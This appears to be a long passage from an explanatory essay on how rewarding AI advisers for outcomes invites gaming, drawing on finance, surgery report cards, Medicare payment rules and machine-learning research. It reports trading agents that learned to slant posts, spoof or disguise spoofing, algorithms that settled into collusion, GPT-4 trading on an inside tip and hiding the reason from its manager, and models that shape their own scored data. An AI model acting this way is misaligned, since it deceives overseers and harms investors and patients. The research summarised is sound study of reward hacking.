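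A manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio by changing the level of risk partway through. Goetzmann and colleagues show that after a period of negative average returns, a manager gets the best ratio for the whole period by borrowing heavily and taking much more risk. An adviser rewarded on its Sharpe ratio for the year would have the same incentive after early losses, regardless of how much its client could afford to lose.

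### A measure that resists gaming

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, set out when a measure can avoid these problems. The central requirement is that someone with no special information cannot expect a better score by departing from the market benchmark, while someone with real information can. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists the other conditions. The measure must produce a single score, use percentage returns and not sums of money, and agree with the standard theory of how markets price risk. A formula that meets them all is

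$$\Theta=\frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the return in period $t$, $r_{f,t}$ the risk-free rate and $\Delta t$ the length of a period in years. The constant $\rho$, usually between 2 and 4, sets how strongly the client dislikes risk. The score $\Theta$ is a yearly return above the risk-free rate. A client with that attitude to risk would value the portfolio as much as a safe investment that paid this extra return.

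With $\rho=3$ and a risk-free rate of zero, a month that gains 0.5% adds $1.005^{-2}$, or 0.99, to the sum, and a month that loses 60% adds $0.4^{-2}$, or 6.25. Larger terms lower the score because $1-\rho$ is negative. Over 99 good months and one bad one, the strategy scores about −25% a year. Each month enters the sum separately, so losses early in the year give no reason to gamble later.

However, this protection holds only for a manager's expected score. On the 70% of three-year records with no loss, the same strategy scores about +6% a year. Training on a calm period would still favour the strategy, because no formula can subtract a loss that has not happened yet.

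Rácz also describes a warning sign that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2010, the doubt ratio. If a fund's monthly returns above the risk-free rate have an average of $\bar x$ and a variance of $s^2$, the doubt ratio is roughly

$$\frac{2\bar x}{s^2}+1$$

An index that beats the risk-free rate by 0.6% a month with a standard deviation of 4.5% has a doubt ratio of about 7. A fund that averages 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5% has suspiciously smooth returns and a ratio of about 400. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 80% of those. But the ratio for Capital Decimation Partners is only about 20, so this test would have missed it.

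Even when performance is measured well, the people who sell advice are still tempted to game their pay. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. They can capture a sizable part of the fees even if the client delays payment, claws back bonuses or fines them for losses. A company that takes a share of the profits as its fee for AI advice would have the same opportunity.

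### Misleading other traders

Unlike hidden risk, manipulation may really benefit the client, at other investors' expense. Researchers have used simulated markets to study whether systems trained only on profit learn to manipulate them.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) rewarded a trading agent for the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Besides buying and selling, the agent chose a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and a small language model wrote a social media post about the share in that mood. A second trader traded in line with the mood of the posts it read. Nobody told the agent what its outputs meant, but it learned to slant the posts so that the second trader's orders helped its own position.

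The agent earned an average of about \$803 a day, 50% more than the \$533 earned by a version that could not post, and it earned more on seven of the nine securities. Profits varied widely, so if the trials were independent, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Both versions traded on the same days, which may make the comparison more reliable than that figure suggests. Byrd measured the gain on the same hours of trading that the agent had trained on. The second trader followed a fixed rule, whereas a human investor might stop believing the posts.

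*Spoofing* means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews earlier simulations in which a trader told only to maximise profit discovered spoofing when it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate trading. Byrd describes that research as a study of detection and evasion, so it is better evidence of how well a system can hide manipulation than of whether it would do so unprompted.

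*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested an agent in a simulated market where a trader could profit purely by moving the price. The agent had to begin and end with no shares, so it could not make money just because the market rose. After 500 practice rounds, it made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were calm or moderately volatile. A conventional program lost money. It had the correct equations for the market but had to estimate their constants from the same amount of data.

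The result is less alarming than it sounds because neither the agent nor any other method made a significant profit at the highest level of volatility, which the researchers based on real Microsoft share prices. The middle level was less than a fifth as volatile. The paper's reward formula also credits the agent immediately for each purchase, when a purchase ought to cost it money. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this decided which direction the agent traded. The agent may have reached a profitable pattern by pursuing the immediate credit, without learning how its trades moved the price.

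### Why traders might hold back together

Traders can also profit at others' expense by competing less. Suppose two traders both know what a share is worth. Each buys when the price is below that value. Their buying pushes the price up towards the value, which reduces their profit on each share. If both buy less, they earn more together.

In a standard model that Albert Kyle published in 1985, let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the size of each trader's order per unit of mispricing, and let $\lambda$ be how far each unit ordered moves the price. With the variance of the mispricing set to 1, the first trader's average profit is

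$$\beta_1\left[1-\lambda(\beta_1+\beta_2)\right]$$

The order sizes in the first two rows below come from Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, and $\lambda$ is 0.47:

| | Order sizes | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Both hold back | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| The first trader cheats | 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

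Holding back earns each trader an eighth more than competing, but either can gain another eighth by cheating. A cartel therefore lasts only if cheating is punished, for example by a period of aggressive trading from the other member.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders in a model of this kind with reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithms sustained profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, adds that this makes prices less informative and the market less liquid, so other investors lose.

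Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that lead trading algorithms to collude. When random trading adds little noise and many investors ignore information about the share's value, the algorithms learn to use price triggers. Each trades cautiously until the price suggests that another has stopped doing so, then trades aggressively. Under other conditions, the cause is a flaw in how the algorithms learn. When an aggressive order loses money by bad luck, the algorithm lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and stops placing them, so it never corrects the estimate. When a cautious order does well by luck, the algorithm repeats it until further results correct the estimate. Over time, all the algorithms become too cautious, which raises their profits.

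The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. His complaint about the word is fair, especially for the second mechanism, in which no algorithm responds to another's cheating, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

### Enforced cartels and shared habits

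Tran and Yu's audit, published in October 2026, tests whether the agents in a market are enforcing a cartel. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and keep the random draws the same as in the original. Any difference in how the rival then behaves must be a response to the cheating. For example, if two firms both charge 1.81 and the researchers force one down to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has fully matched the cut.

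The audit first applied the test to simple learning algorithms like those in the study by Dou and colleagues. In a game where two firms set prices, when one algorithm cheated by cutting its price, the other punished it by cutting its own price 1.3 times as much. In the trading market, the algorithms held back almost as much as a cartel would, but they did not react to cheating, and cheating was profitable. This supports the explanation based on flawed learning. With less noise, the algorithms reacted, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable, so the audit found little evidence that price triggers deter cheating effectively.

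Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning. Two copies of one model, trading against each other, learned to set their order size equal to the share value stated in their instructions. In one market this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. But each copy traded the same way when it was alone, and in a market with less random trading the same strategy produced a nearly competitive result.

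In the price-setting game, the researchers trained the model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep prices high because the rival matched any cut. In separate runs, they trained it against a rival that kept undercutting, and it learned to match the cuts. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The researchers then forced one copy in each pair to cut its price by 10%. The model trained against the copying rival did not respond, so the cut was profitable, whereas the model trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut and made it unprofitable. Only the second pair was enforcing a cartel, even though the two pairs' prices and profits looked the same.

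The enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even then price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The model also never learned to start a price war against the undercutting rival, though this would have earned more than matching the rival's cuts. It tried one only 5 to 23 times per run, in roughly 40,000 responses to undercutting, so training had few examples to reinforce. When the researchers made it start a price war in one response in ten, the model learned to do so, but mostly in situations similar to those where it had been forced to. A model that tried more varied strategies during training might find profitable punishments on its own.

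Reading what the models write is a poor substitute for this test. Tran and Yu prompted language models to set prices without further training. Several wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, retaliated. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Traders that could message each other mostly proposed acting together, then did nothing when one of them cheated. Messages may matter more in other markets, since the survey of market structure reports that sellers in some simulated auctions colluded more when they could talk.

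### Trading on an inside tip

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm. They put it under pressure with messages about the firm's poor results, then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and it consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. In 2025 Apollo researchers used the same scenario to test lie detectors on a newer model, Llama 3.3, which also made insider trades and concealed them.

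The researchers only prompted GPT-4, which nobody had trained on trading profits. Their experiment shows that a model can trade on inside information without such training, but not that outcome rewards teach it to. Inside information is unusually profitable, so if an adviser traded on it during training, a reward based on returns would make the adviser do so more often.

### Rules written for people

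US law has treated schemes to talk up a share and then sell it as fraud since at least 1934, and Congress banned spoofing in 2010. But whether an order counts as spoofing depends on the trader's intent, and Tran and Yu point out that competition law targets agreements between people. If a firm's AI adviser learned to manipulate prices because it was rewarded for profit, there may be no intent or agreement for investigators to find.

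In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that they might collude or manipulate markets without their managers' knowledge. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, listed badly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report.

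## How advisers change the outcomes they are scored on

A trading adviser that moves prices changes the market that produces its score. Advisers can also change their results without breaking any rule. They can change who is counted, for example by steering difficult patients elsewhere. They can also change what happens to those who are counted, because doctors and clients act on advice and the recorded result reflects those actions.

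Few AI advisers in published research learn from live outcomes, so the best evidence on selective counting comes from human professionals whose pay or reputation depends on results.

### Surgeons with published death rates

In 1989, New York became the first US state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). It began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

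Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had dropped from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that deaths among older bypass patients had fallen by 33% in New York over five years, compared with 19% nationally.

The death rate among surgical patients can fall while more people die, if surgeons turn away the sickest. Imagine 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones that the adjustment formula rates as equally risky. Surgery cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10% in severe cases and from 3% to 2% in mild ones. If surgeons operate on everyone, 12 patients die, or 6%. If they turn away half of the severe cases, the death rate among surgical patients falls to 4.7%, but 17 people die in all.

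Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore studied patients who might need the operation as well as those who had it. They used records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly heart attack patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons who worry about rankings have little influence on who arrives at the hospital with one. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began with trends in other states.

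The report cards led to more bypass operations, but surgeons shifted them towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals became better matched, which was a benefit, but overall, costs rose and health got worse, especially among sicker patients. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a 2016 meta-analysis, describes the estimated rise of about 0.45 percentage points in average mortality as statistically marginal. The method also assumes that nothing else changed the trend in those two states, and it covers only the first few years.

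Surgeons' own accounts suggest that they selected patients. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. This selection is compatible with the falling death rates, because surgery may have improved for those who got it while some who needed it went without.

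Surgeons can improve their scores by choosing patients when they know something about a patient's risk that the adjustment formula leaves out. For example, two patients may both have diabetes on file, but one may have a much more severe case. Chance can also give surgeons a reason to turn down risky patients, even if the formula is fair. A few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of the rankings, and a bad ranking hurts a surgeon more than a good one helps.

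An AI adviser that reads all of a patient's notes could have the same advantage over the formula used to score it. There is no direct evidence of this risk yet, since the medical advisers described so far do not choose their patients.

### Readmission penalties

Since October 2012 Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of discharge. The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and can reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. A hospital can avoid them by preparing patients better for going home. It can also keep a returning patient "under observation" without formally admitting them, which does not count as a readmission. A death at home does not count either.

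Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues found that readmissions for the three conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Observation stays rose over the same years, but no faster at the hospitals where readmissions fell most, which suggests that relabelling readmissions as observation stays was not the main cause. Christopher Ody and colleagues later traced about half of the fall in risk-adjusted rates to a 2011 change that let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. The extra diagnoses made patients appear sicker, which lowered the risk-adjusted rate even if the number of readmissions stayed the same.

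Researchers disagree about whether the programme caused deaths. Ankur Gupta and colleagues studied 115,245 heart failure patients and found that as readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues examined 8.3 million hospital stays and found that deaths after discharge for heart failure, which were already rising, rose by an extra 0.25 percentage points once the penalties began. For pneumonia the extra rise was 0.40 points. The increase came mainly from patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping out people who needed a bed. Deaths after heart attacks did not rise.

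Rohan Khera and colleagues analysed similar records and found no change in the trend when Medicare announced or introduced the penalties. Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues compared hospitals and found that those that reduced readmissions more had slightly better trends in deaths after discharge, although the link was weak. If turning patients away had caused many deaths, those hospitals would probably have had worse trends.

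That comparison is the best evidence against a large harm, but it cannot exclude a small one. Almost every general hospital came under the programme at the same time, so there is no good comparison group. Hospitals may also have stopped admitting milder cases, which would raise the death rate among the remaining patients regardless of what happened after discharge.

A designer could easily write a training reward with the same gap by accident. An adviser rewarded for each patient who stays out of hospital for 30 days would receive the full reward for a patient who died at home on day three, unless the designer scored death separately.

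### Funds that disappear

Investment firms can improve their apparent record by closing funds that perform badly. Suppose a firm runs 20 funds with no skill, whose yearly returns vary around the market's with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After a year it closes the worse half. The ten remaining funds have beaten the market by about 4 percentage points on average, so the firm looks skilled to a customer who considers only the funds still on sale.

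In a 2002 study of US mutual funds, Mark Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out funds that had since closed inflated average returns by 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows with the length of the sample because more funds have time to fail.

Some firms also start several small funds privately and open only the successful ones to the public. Richard Evans found in 2010 that such funds beat others by 3.5 percentage points a year, adjusted for risk, while they were private. The advantage disappeared once they opened to the public.

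AI advisers are easy to copy, so a firm could start hundreds of versions with slightly different settings and advertise only those that did well. A customer who didn't know how many versions had failed could not tell how much luck had contributed to the advertised results. This is a risk, but Evans's evidence is about ordinary funds and does not show that firms do this with AI advisers.

### Medicare pays technology companies by results

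In July 2026 Medicare began ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year experiment that pays care companies according to their patients' results. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* lists the AI doctor start-up Doctronic and the wearable maker Whoop among the first participants. Payments are low, and several executives told the outlet that companies will have to rely on software and AI to deliver care at that price. Omada Health, a large digital health company, stayed out because it judged the payments would not cover the cost of good care.

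CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms. (CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare.) A patient counts as a success only if the company reports every required measure on time and the patient meets every target that applies:

| Condition | Most a company can earn per patient in the first year | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
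| High blood pressure, or two of: unhealthy cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | Systolic blood pressure below 130 or down by 15; body mass index below 30 without much weight gain, or 5% weight loss; cholesterol and HbA1c targets where relevant |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or clogged arteries | $420 | The same blood pressure and weight targets; in diabetes, HbA1c below 7.5% or down by one point |
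| Chronic muscle, bone or joint pain | $180 | Better scores for function, with pain no more than two points worse on a scale of 0 to 10 |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | For patients who start with a score of at least 10, a fall of five points on a depression questionnaire or four on an anxiety one |

The physical measures are surrogate endpoints, and the others rely on patients' own reports. The formula does not reward longer life or fewer heart attacks.

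Medicare pays up to half of its share during the year and holds back the rest. If $a$ is the fraction of patients who succeed, the company ends up with this fraction of the full amount:

$$\min\left(1,\;\max\left(0.5,\;\frac{a}{0.5}\right)\right)$$

For a company with 1,000 patients in the $360 group, Medicare's share is 80%, or $288 per patient. The company receives $144,000 if 250 patients succeed and $288,000 if 500 do, so each extra success in that range adds $576. Below 250 or above 500, extra successes don't change the payment. CMS can expel companies that fall too far short, but a company that expects to reach 500 has no direct financial reason to work on its hardest cases. A separate deduction applies if more than 10% of patients start certain equivalent treatments elsewhere.

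### Guards against picking easy patients

CMS designed several rules to limit selection. Improvement targets depend on where the patient starts, so someone with a systolic pressure of 160 needs to reach 145, not 130. Patients who leave or lose touch still count, and a missing final measurement counts as a failure, so dropping patients who do badly doesn't improve the score the way dropping losing funds improves a fund company's record.

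CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets further limits. A company can propose medical exclusions for CMS to approve, but it cannot exclude a whole condition, and it can remove a patient only for reasons such as a move out of its area. Overtreatment is an easy way to lower blood pressure, but CMS can audit companies and expel those that persistently overtreat. It will also publish each company's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were.

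The payment itself is not adjusted for how ill the patient is, as McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* notes. A patient with only high blood pressure has to meet the blood pressure target and avoid gaining much weight. One who also has obesity, prediabetes and unhealthy cholesterol has to meet four demanding targets for the same $360. If patients had an independent 80% chance of meeting each target, the first would have a 64% chance of meeting both and the second a 41% chance of meeting all four. A company would therefore earn the maximum if all its patients were like the first, but not if they were all like the second.

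A patient's starting point also affects how much improvement is needed. A patient at 131 needs a drop of only two points to get below 130, while a patient at 160 needs 15. Companies may advertise directly to patients, so they could fill their lists with easier cases without refusing anyone. This selection might also happen unintentionally. Robert Longyear, a health policy consultant, told Rebernik for *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program* (2026) that people who sign up may already be more comfortable with health apps or more active in looking after themselves.

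Some patients will also meet a target without any help. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure varies from day to day around an average of 140, with a standard deviation of 10. If the starting measurement is 155, there is an even chance that a later reading will be at least 15 points lower. The psychiatrist Robert Trestman told Rebernik that depression often lifts on its own within a year. Companies that recruit people when they feel worst will therefore be credited with some improvements they did not cause.

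In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a control group that cannot join the programme for 12 months. Because this happens after people apply, enthusiasm for apps should be equally common in both groups. Comparing the groups can show whether the programme as a whole helps the kind of people who apply. But the payment formula does not subtract the control group's improvement, so a company earns the same for a recovery it caused as for one that would have happened anyway.

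The timing rule weakened between the two documents. The request for applications required final results at the end of the year, even if a patient had reached the target earlier, to make sure the improvement lasted. The later guidance lets companies submit successful results up to 90 days early for the physical conditions and up to 180 days early for pain and mental health. If the patient then gets worse, the success still counts, though CMS will monitor the later readings.

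### What is known about ACCESS so far

*New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that CMS had accepted 160 organisations by September 2026. *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (NCPA, 2026) reports that CMS was still sending patients letters about the programme in late November. The first results that can count towards payment are not due until January 2027 for pain and mental health, and April for the physical conditions. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether patients are healthier or whether companies are choosing easy patients.

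ACCESS pays the company for meeting targets, and its rules do not require the company to train its AI on them. A company could still use the targets as a training reward, and would have a commercial reason to. If it did, the AI's reward would have the gaps described above. For example, an adviser that wrote the company's advertisements could learn which wording attracts patients who meet the targets.

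Paying for outcomes is spreading before the results are known. CMS will add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation to its ACCESS model in spring 2027, according to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and has proposed outcome payments for AI in prevention and screening. Most employers and health plans in a survey covered by Gleeson (2026), in *Employers increasingly tie digital health payments to outcomes, PHTI survey finds*, also tied payments for digital health products to clinical and financial results.

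Altchek (2026) and the investor Adam Boehler, who both have a stake in the market, propose a weaker link between payment and outcomes in *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices*. They suggest tying 20% of payment to outcomes and comparing each company with others whose patients are similarly complex. That would reduce the reward for choosing easy patients, but the comparison would depend on the same kind of adjustment that missed risks surgeons could see.

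### Predictions that change what they predict

An adviser can also influence its score when everyone stays in the count. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of this in 2020 under the name performative prediction. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. In theirs, the source depends on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the cases that arise once people act on its predictions, and $\ell$ for the error on each case $z$, the model's average error in use is

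$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=E_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The settings appear twice. A model can lower its error by predicting the world better, or by making the world easier to predict.

Developers usually handle changing data by retraining on recent cases. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the cases it produces gives back the same model. They proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

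$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ is how strongly the slope of the error responds to changes in the model or data. Retraining settles on a single stable model if people react only mildly to predictions, but if they react strongly, it may never settle, or there may be several stable models. The proof requires a smooth error with one minimum, which large neural networks do not have, so the result is only a guide for them.

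A stable model can still lead to bad outcomes for patients. Suppose that 50% of patients survive with a treatment and 20% survive without it, and that doctors give it only when predicted survival is at least 30%. If a model predicts 50%, doctors treat the patients and 50% survive, but if it predicts 20%, doctors withhold the treatment and only 20% survive. Both predictions are exactly right, so retraining would change neither. The theorem does not apply because a tiny change in the prediction around 30% reverses the doctors' decision.

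A reward for accuracy would favour the second model, even though 30 more patients in every hundred die under it. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, counted as 1 for survival and 0 for death. This error averages 0.25 for the first model and 0.16 for the second, because an outcome that usually goes the same way is easier to forecast.

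### When withholding treatment proves the model right

Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues studied how accurate such a model would appear to a hospital monitoring it. One of their examples is radiotherapy for advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so a model that predicts survival will give them a poor prognosis, and a doctor might decide to spare them the burden of radiotherapy. But these tumours can respond especially well to radiation.

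Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Its survival model was trained on data from years when every patient received radiotherapy. The hospital now withholds radiotherapy from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment follows the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
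| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Chance that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The last row shows results on a standard test of medical models, with ties counting as half. The model's measured accuracy improves even though thirty more patients die, because the patients it gave a poor prognosis now do worse.

Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the problem at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 10% survived. But if a team responded by retraining the model on the new records, it would predict 10% and pass both checks, and its use would still lead to these patients being denied treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model's predicted probabilities match the results both before and after a hospital adopts it, the model has not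 changed outcomes for the groups it distinguishes. A hospital that adopts a model to improve survival should therefore expect the model's original predictions to become wrong.

The proofs show that this can happen in simplified settings, but they don't measure how often it happens in hospitals. The same reasoning applies to a benign case, in which a model warns of a high risk, doctors intervene, the patient lives, and the warning counts as an error. An adviser rewarded only for accurate forecasts would get more reward by giving warnings that nobody acts on.

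### The asthma patients

Past decisions affect outcomes in the same way, so a model can pick up the problem from its training data. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known case in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

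Pneumonia patients who also had asthma did die less often than average. Hospitals considered the combination so dangerous that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have removed that treatment.

The most accurate model was a neural network, but nobody could inspect what it had learned. It was trained on the same data, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, and possibly others that no one had noticed. The researchers therefore chose a simpler, less accurate model. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted an interpretable model to records of 14,199 patients, they found the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for chest pain and heart disease, which also tend to bring patients faster care.

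Unlike the sepsis records, which made heavy treatment look harmful, these records make a dangerous condition look harmless because doctors treat it well. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would reproduce the error, because those patients received the same extra care.

### When training rewards influence

None of these models had the goal of changing its data. Whether training can give a system that goal depends on how the system receives its reward. In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike examined when a system gets more reward if its outputs change its later inputs. They call this effect auto-induced distributional shift.

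A model trained on a fixed set of records has no such incentive, because nothing it outputs during training can alter the records. A system rewarded only for the present step also lacks the incentive. Reinforcement learning usually also counts the value of the next situation, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$, as it did for the AI Clinician. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in the stability condition.) Setting $\gamma$ to zero removes the next situation from the calculation, but if $\gamma$ is above zero, the system gains by bringing about situations in which reward is easy to earn.

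Krueger and colleagues showed that the incentive can return even when $\gamma$ is zero. They built a small test in which one action gave slightly more immediate reward but lowered the reward at the next step. Systems trained only on immediate reward took that action, as intended. They then added population-based training, a common method that runs several copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. Copies that gave up immediate reward accumulated more reward over time, so the method selected them.

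Developers can create an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose a company scores a health coach each month on the share of its current users who reach their targets. With a gentle style, 60% succeed every month. With a harsh style, 58% succeed in the first month, but the users who struggle most then leave, and 75% of those who remain succeed in each later month. Training on each month's result alone favours the gentle style. If the company tries both styles for a year and keeps the one with the better average, it will choose the harsh one, which averages about 74%. Counting everyone who left, as ACCESS does, would remove that advantage.

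By this account, most of the advisers described so far have little incentive to shape their inputs. The investment adviser of Sun and colleagues learned from prices that its choices could not affect, and the AI Clinician learned from old records. The incentive would be stronger for the health assistant that Silver and Sutton propose, which would keep learning from the same user. That assistant is supposed to change its user's future, so setting $\gamma$ to zero would prevent it from planning a course of treatment. But it can earn the same reward by making the user easier to score as by improving the user's health.

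Krueger and colleagues weakened the outer loop by moving the copies between environments at regular intervals, so that no copy stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. A company could rotate health coaches among groups of users in the same way, but a patient with a chronic disease would then keep losing an adviser that knew their history.

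## Remedies and the case for keeping outcome rewards

Each remedy described so far repairs one kind of reward. Scaling returns by the quality of the reasoning discourages invented facts, penalties discourage vague diagnoses, and a manipulation-proof measure removes the expected gain from selling insurance against crashes. Broader remedies change who judges the adviser, when they judge it, or how far training can go. These can also be gamed, and some give up the main attraction of outcome rewards, which is that an adviser can learn something its teachers do not know.

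### Judging the steps

Process supervision addresses delay, luck and the gaming of outcome measures, because a judge scores each step without waiting for the result. Ought compares this to engineers' trust in the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch, which came from understanding its parts and the plan for deploying them. Similarly, an adviser on iron supplements could establish what benefit the user wants, search for studies, discard those with unsuitable patients or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A reviewer can check any of these steps in minutes, while the effect on the user's health might take years to appear.

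Ought also admits that the history of machine learning counts against its approach. Systems trained end to end on results replaced earlier vision and language programs, which were structured and had understandable parts. A commenter on Ought's essay added that whoever maintains a process-based system will face strong pressure to replace it with one trained end to end.

A recent test comes from forecasting. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to research questions about future events and state a probability, without using the actual outcomes as a reward. The model works in segments. At the end of each one, it writes down its evidence and current probability and clears everything else from its working text. A second language model scores the segment from 0 to 1 on its searches, use of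 evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. A segment with a serious fault, such as a made-up fact, gets −1 whatever its other scores are.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. On 126 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, process rewards improved the score from 0.162 to 0.147. On 229 questions from another benchmark, the score improved from 0.192 to 0.151, compared with 0.184 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The betting market still scored better on the Polymarket questions, at 0.134.

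The main results include no matching model trained on outcomes, so they show that process rewards can improve forecasts but not that process rewards work better than outcome rewards. The benefit also depends on how the judge scores attempts. When it gave one score for a whole attempt instead of one per segment, one of the two training methods lowered the model's accuracy on the Polymarket questions from 70% to 65%.

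Chai and colleagues also examined 150 attempts by leading models on 30 live questions. The models picked the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it did not. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning. But the errors may have made little difference to accuracy, in which case rewarding models for avoiding them would tidy the reasoning without improving the advice. Thirty questions are too few to tell whether the errors affected accuracy.

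An adviser can game a process judge by writing whatever the judge tends to approve. Xiao and colleagues' trading model did something similar when it attached a quotation and a source to a false claim about Microsoft's share price.

### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

An adviser that takes several steps can use an early one to make a later reward easier to earn. Suppose a health adviser tells a patient when to take a first blood pressure reading, then recommends treatment, and earns a reward if the pressure is 15 points lower a year later. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes some of that reward back to the first step, so the adviser could learn to ask for the first reading at a stressful time of day. A doctor who read the conversation might see nothing wrong with the request.

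Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind project, remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each situation $s$, training favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

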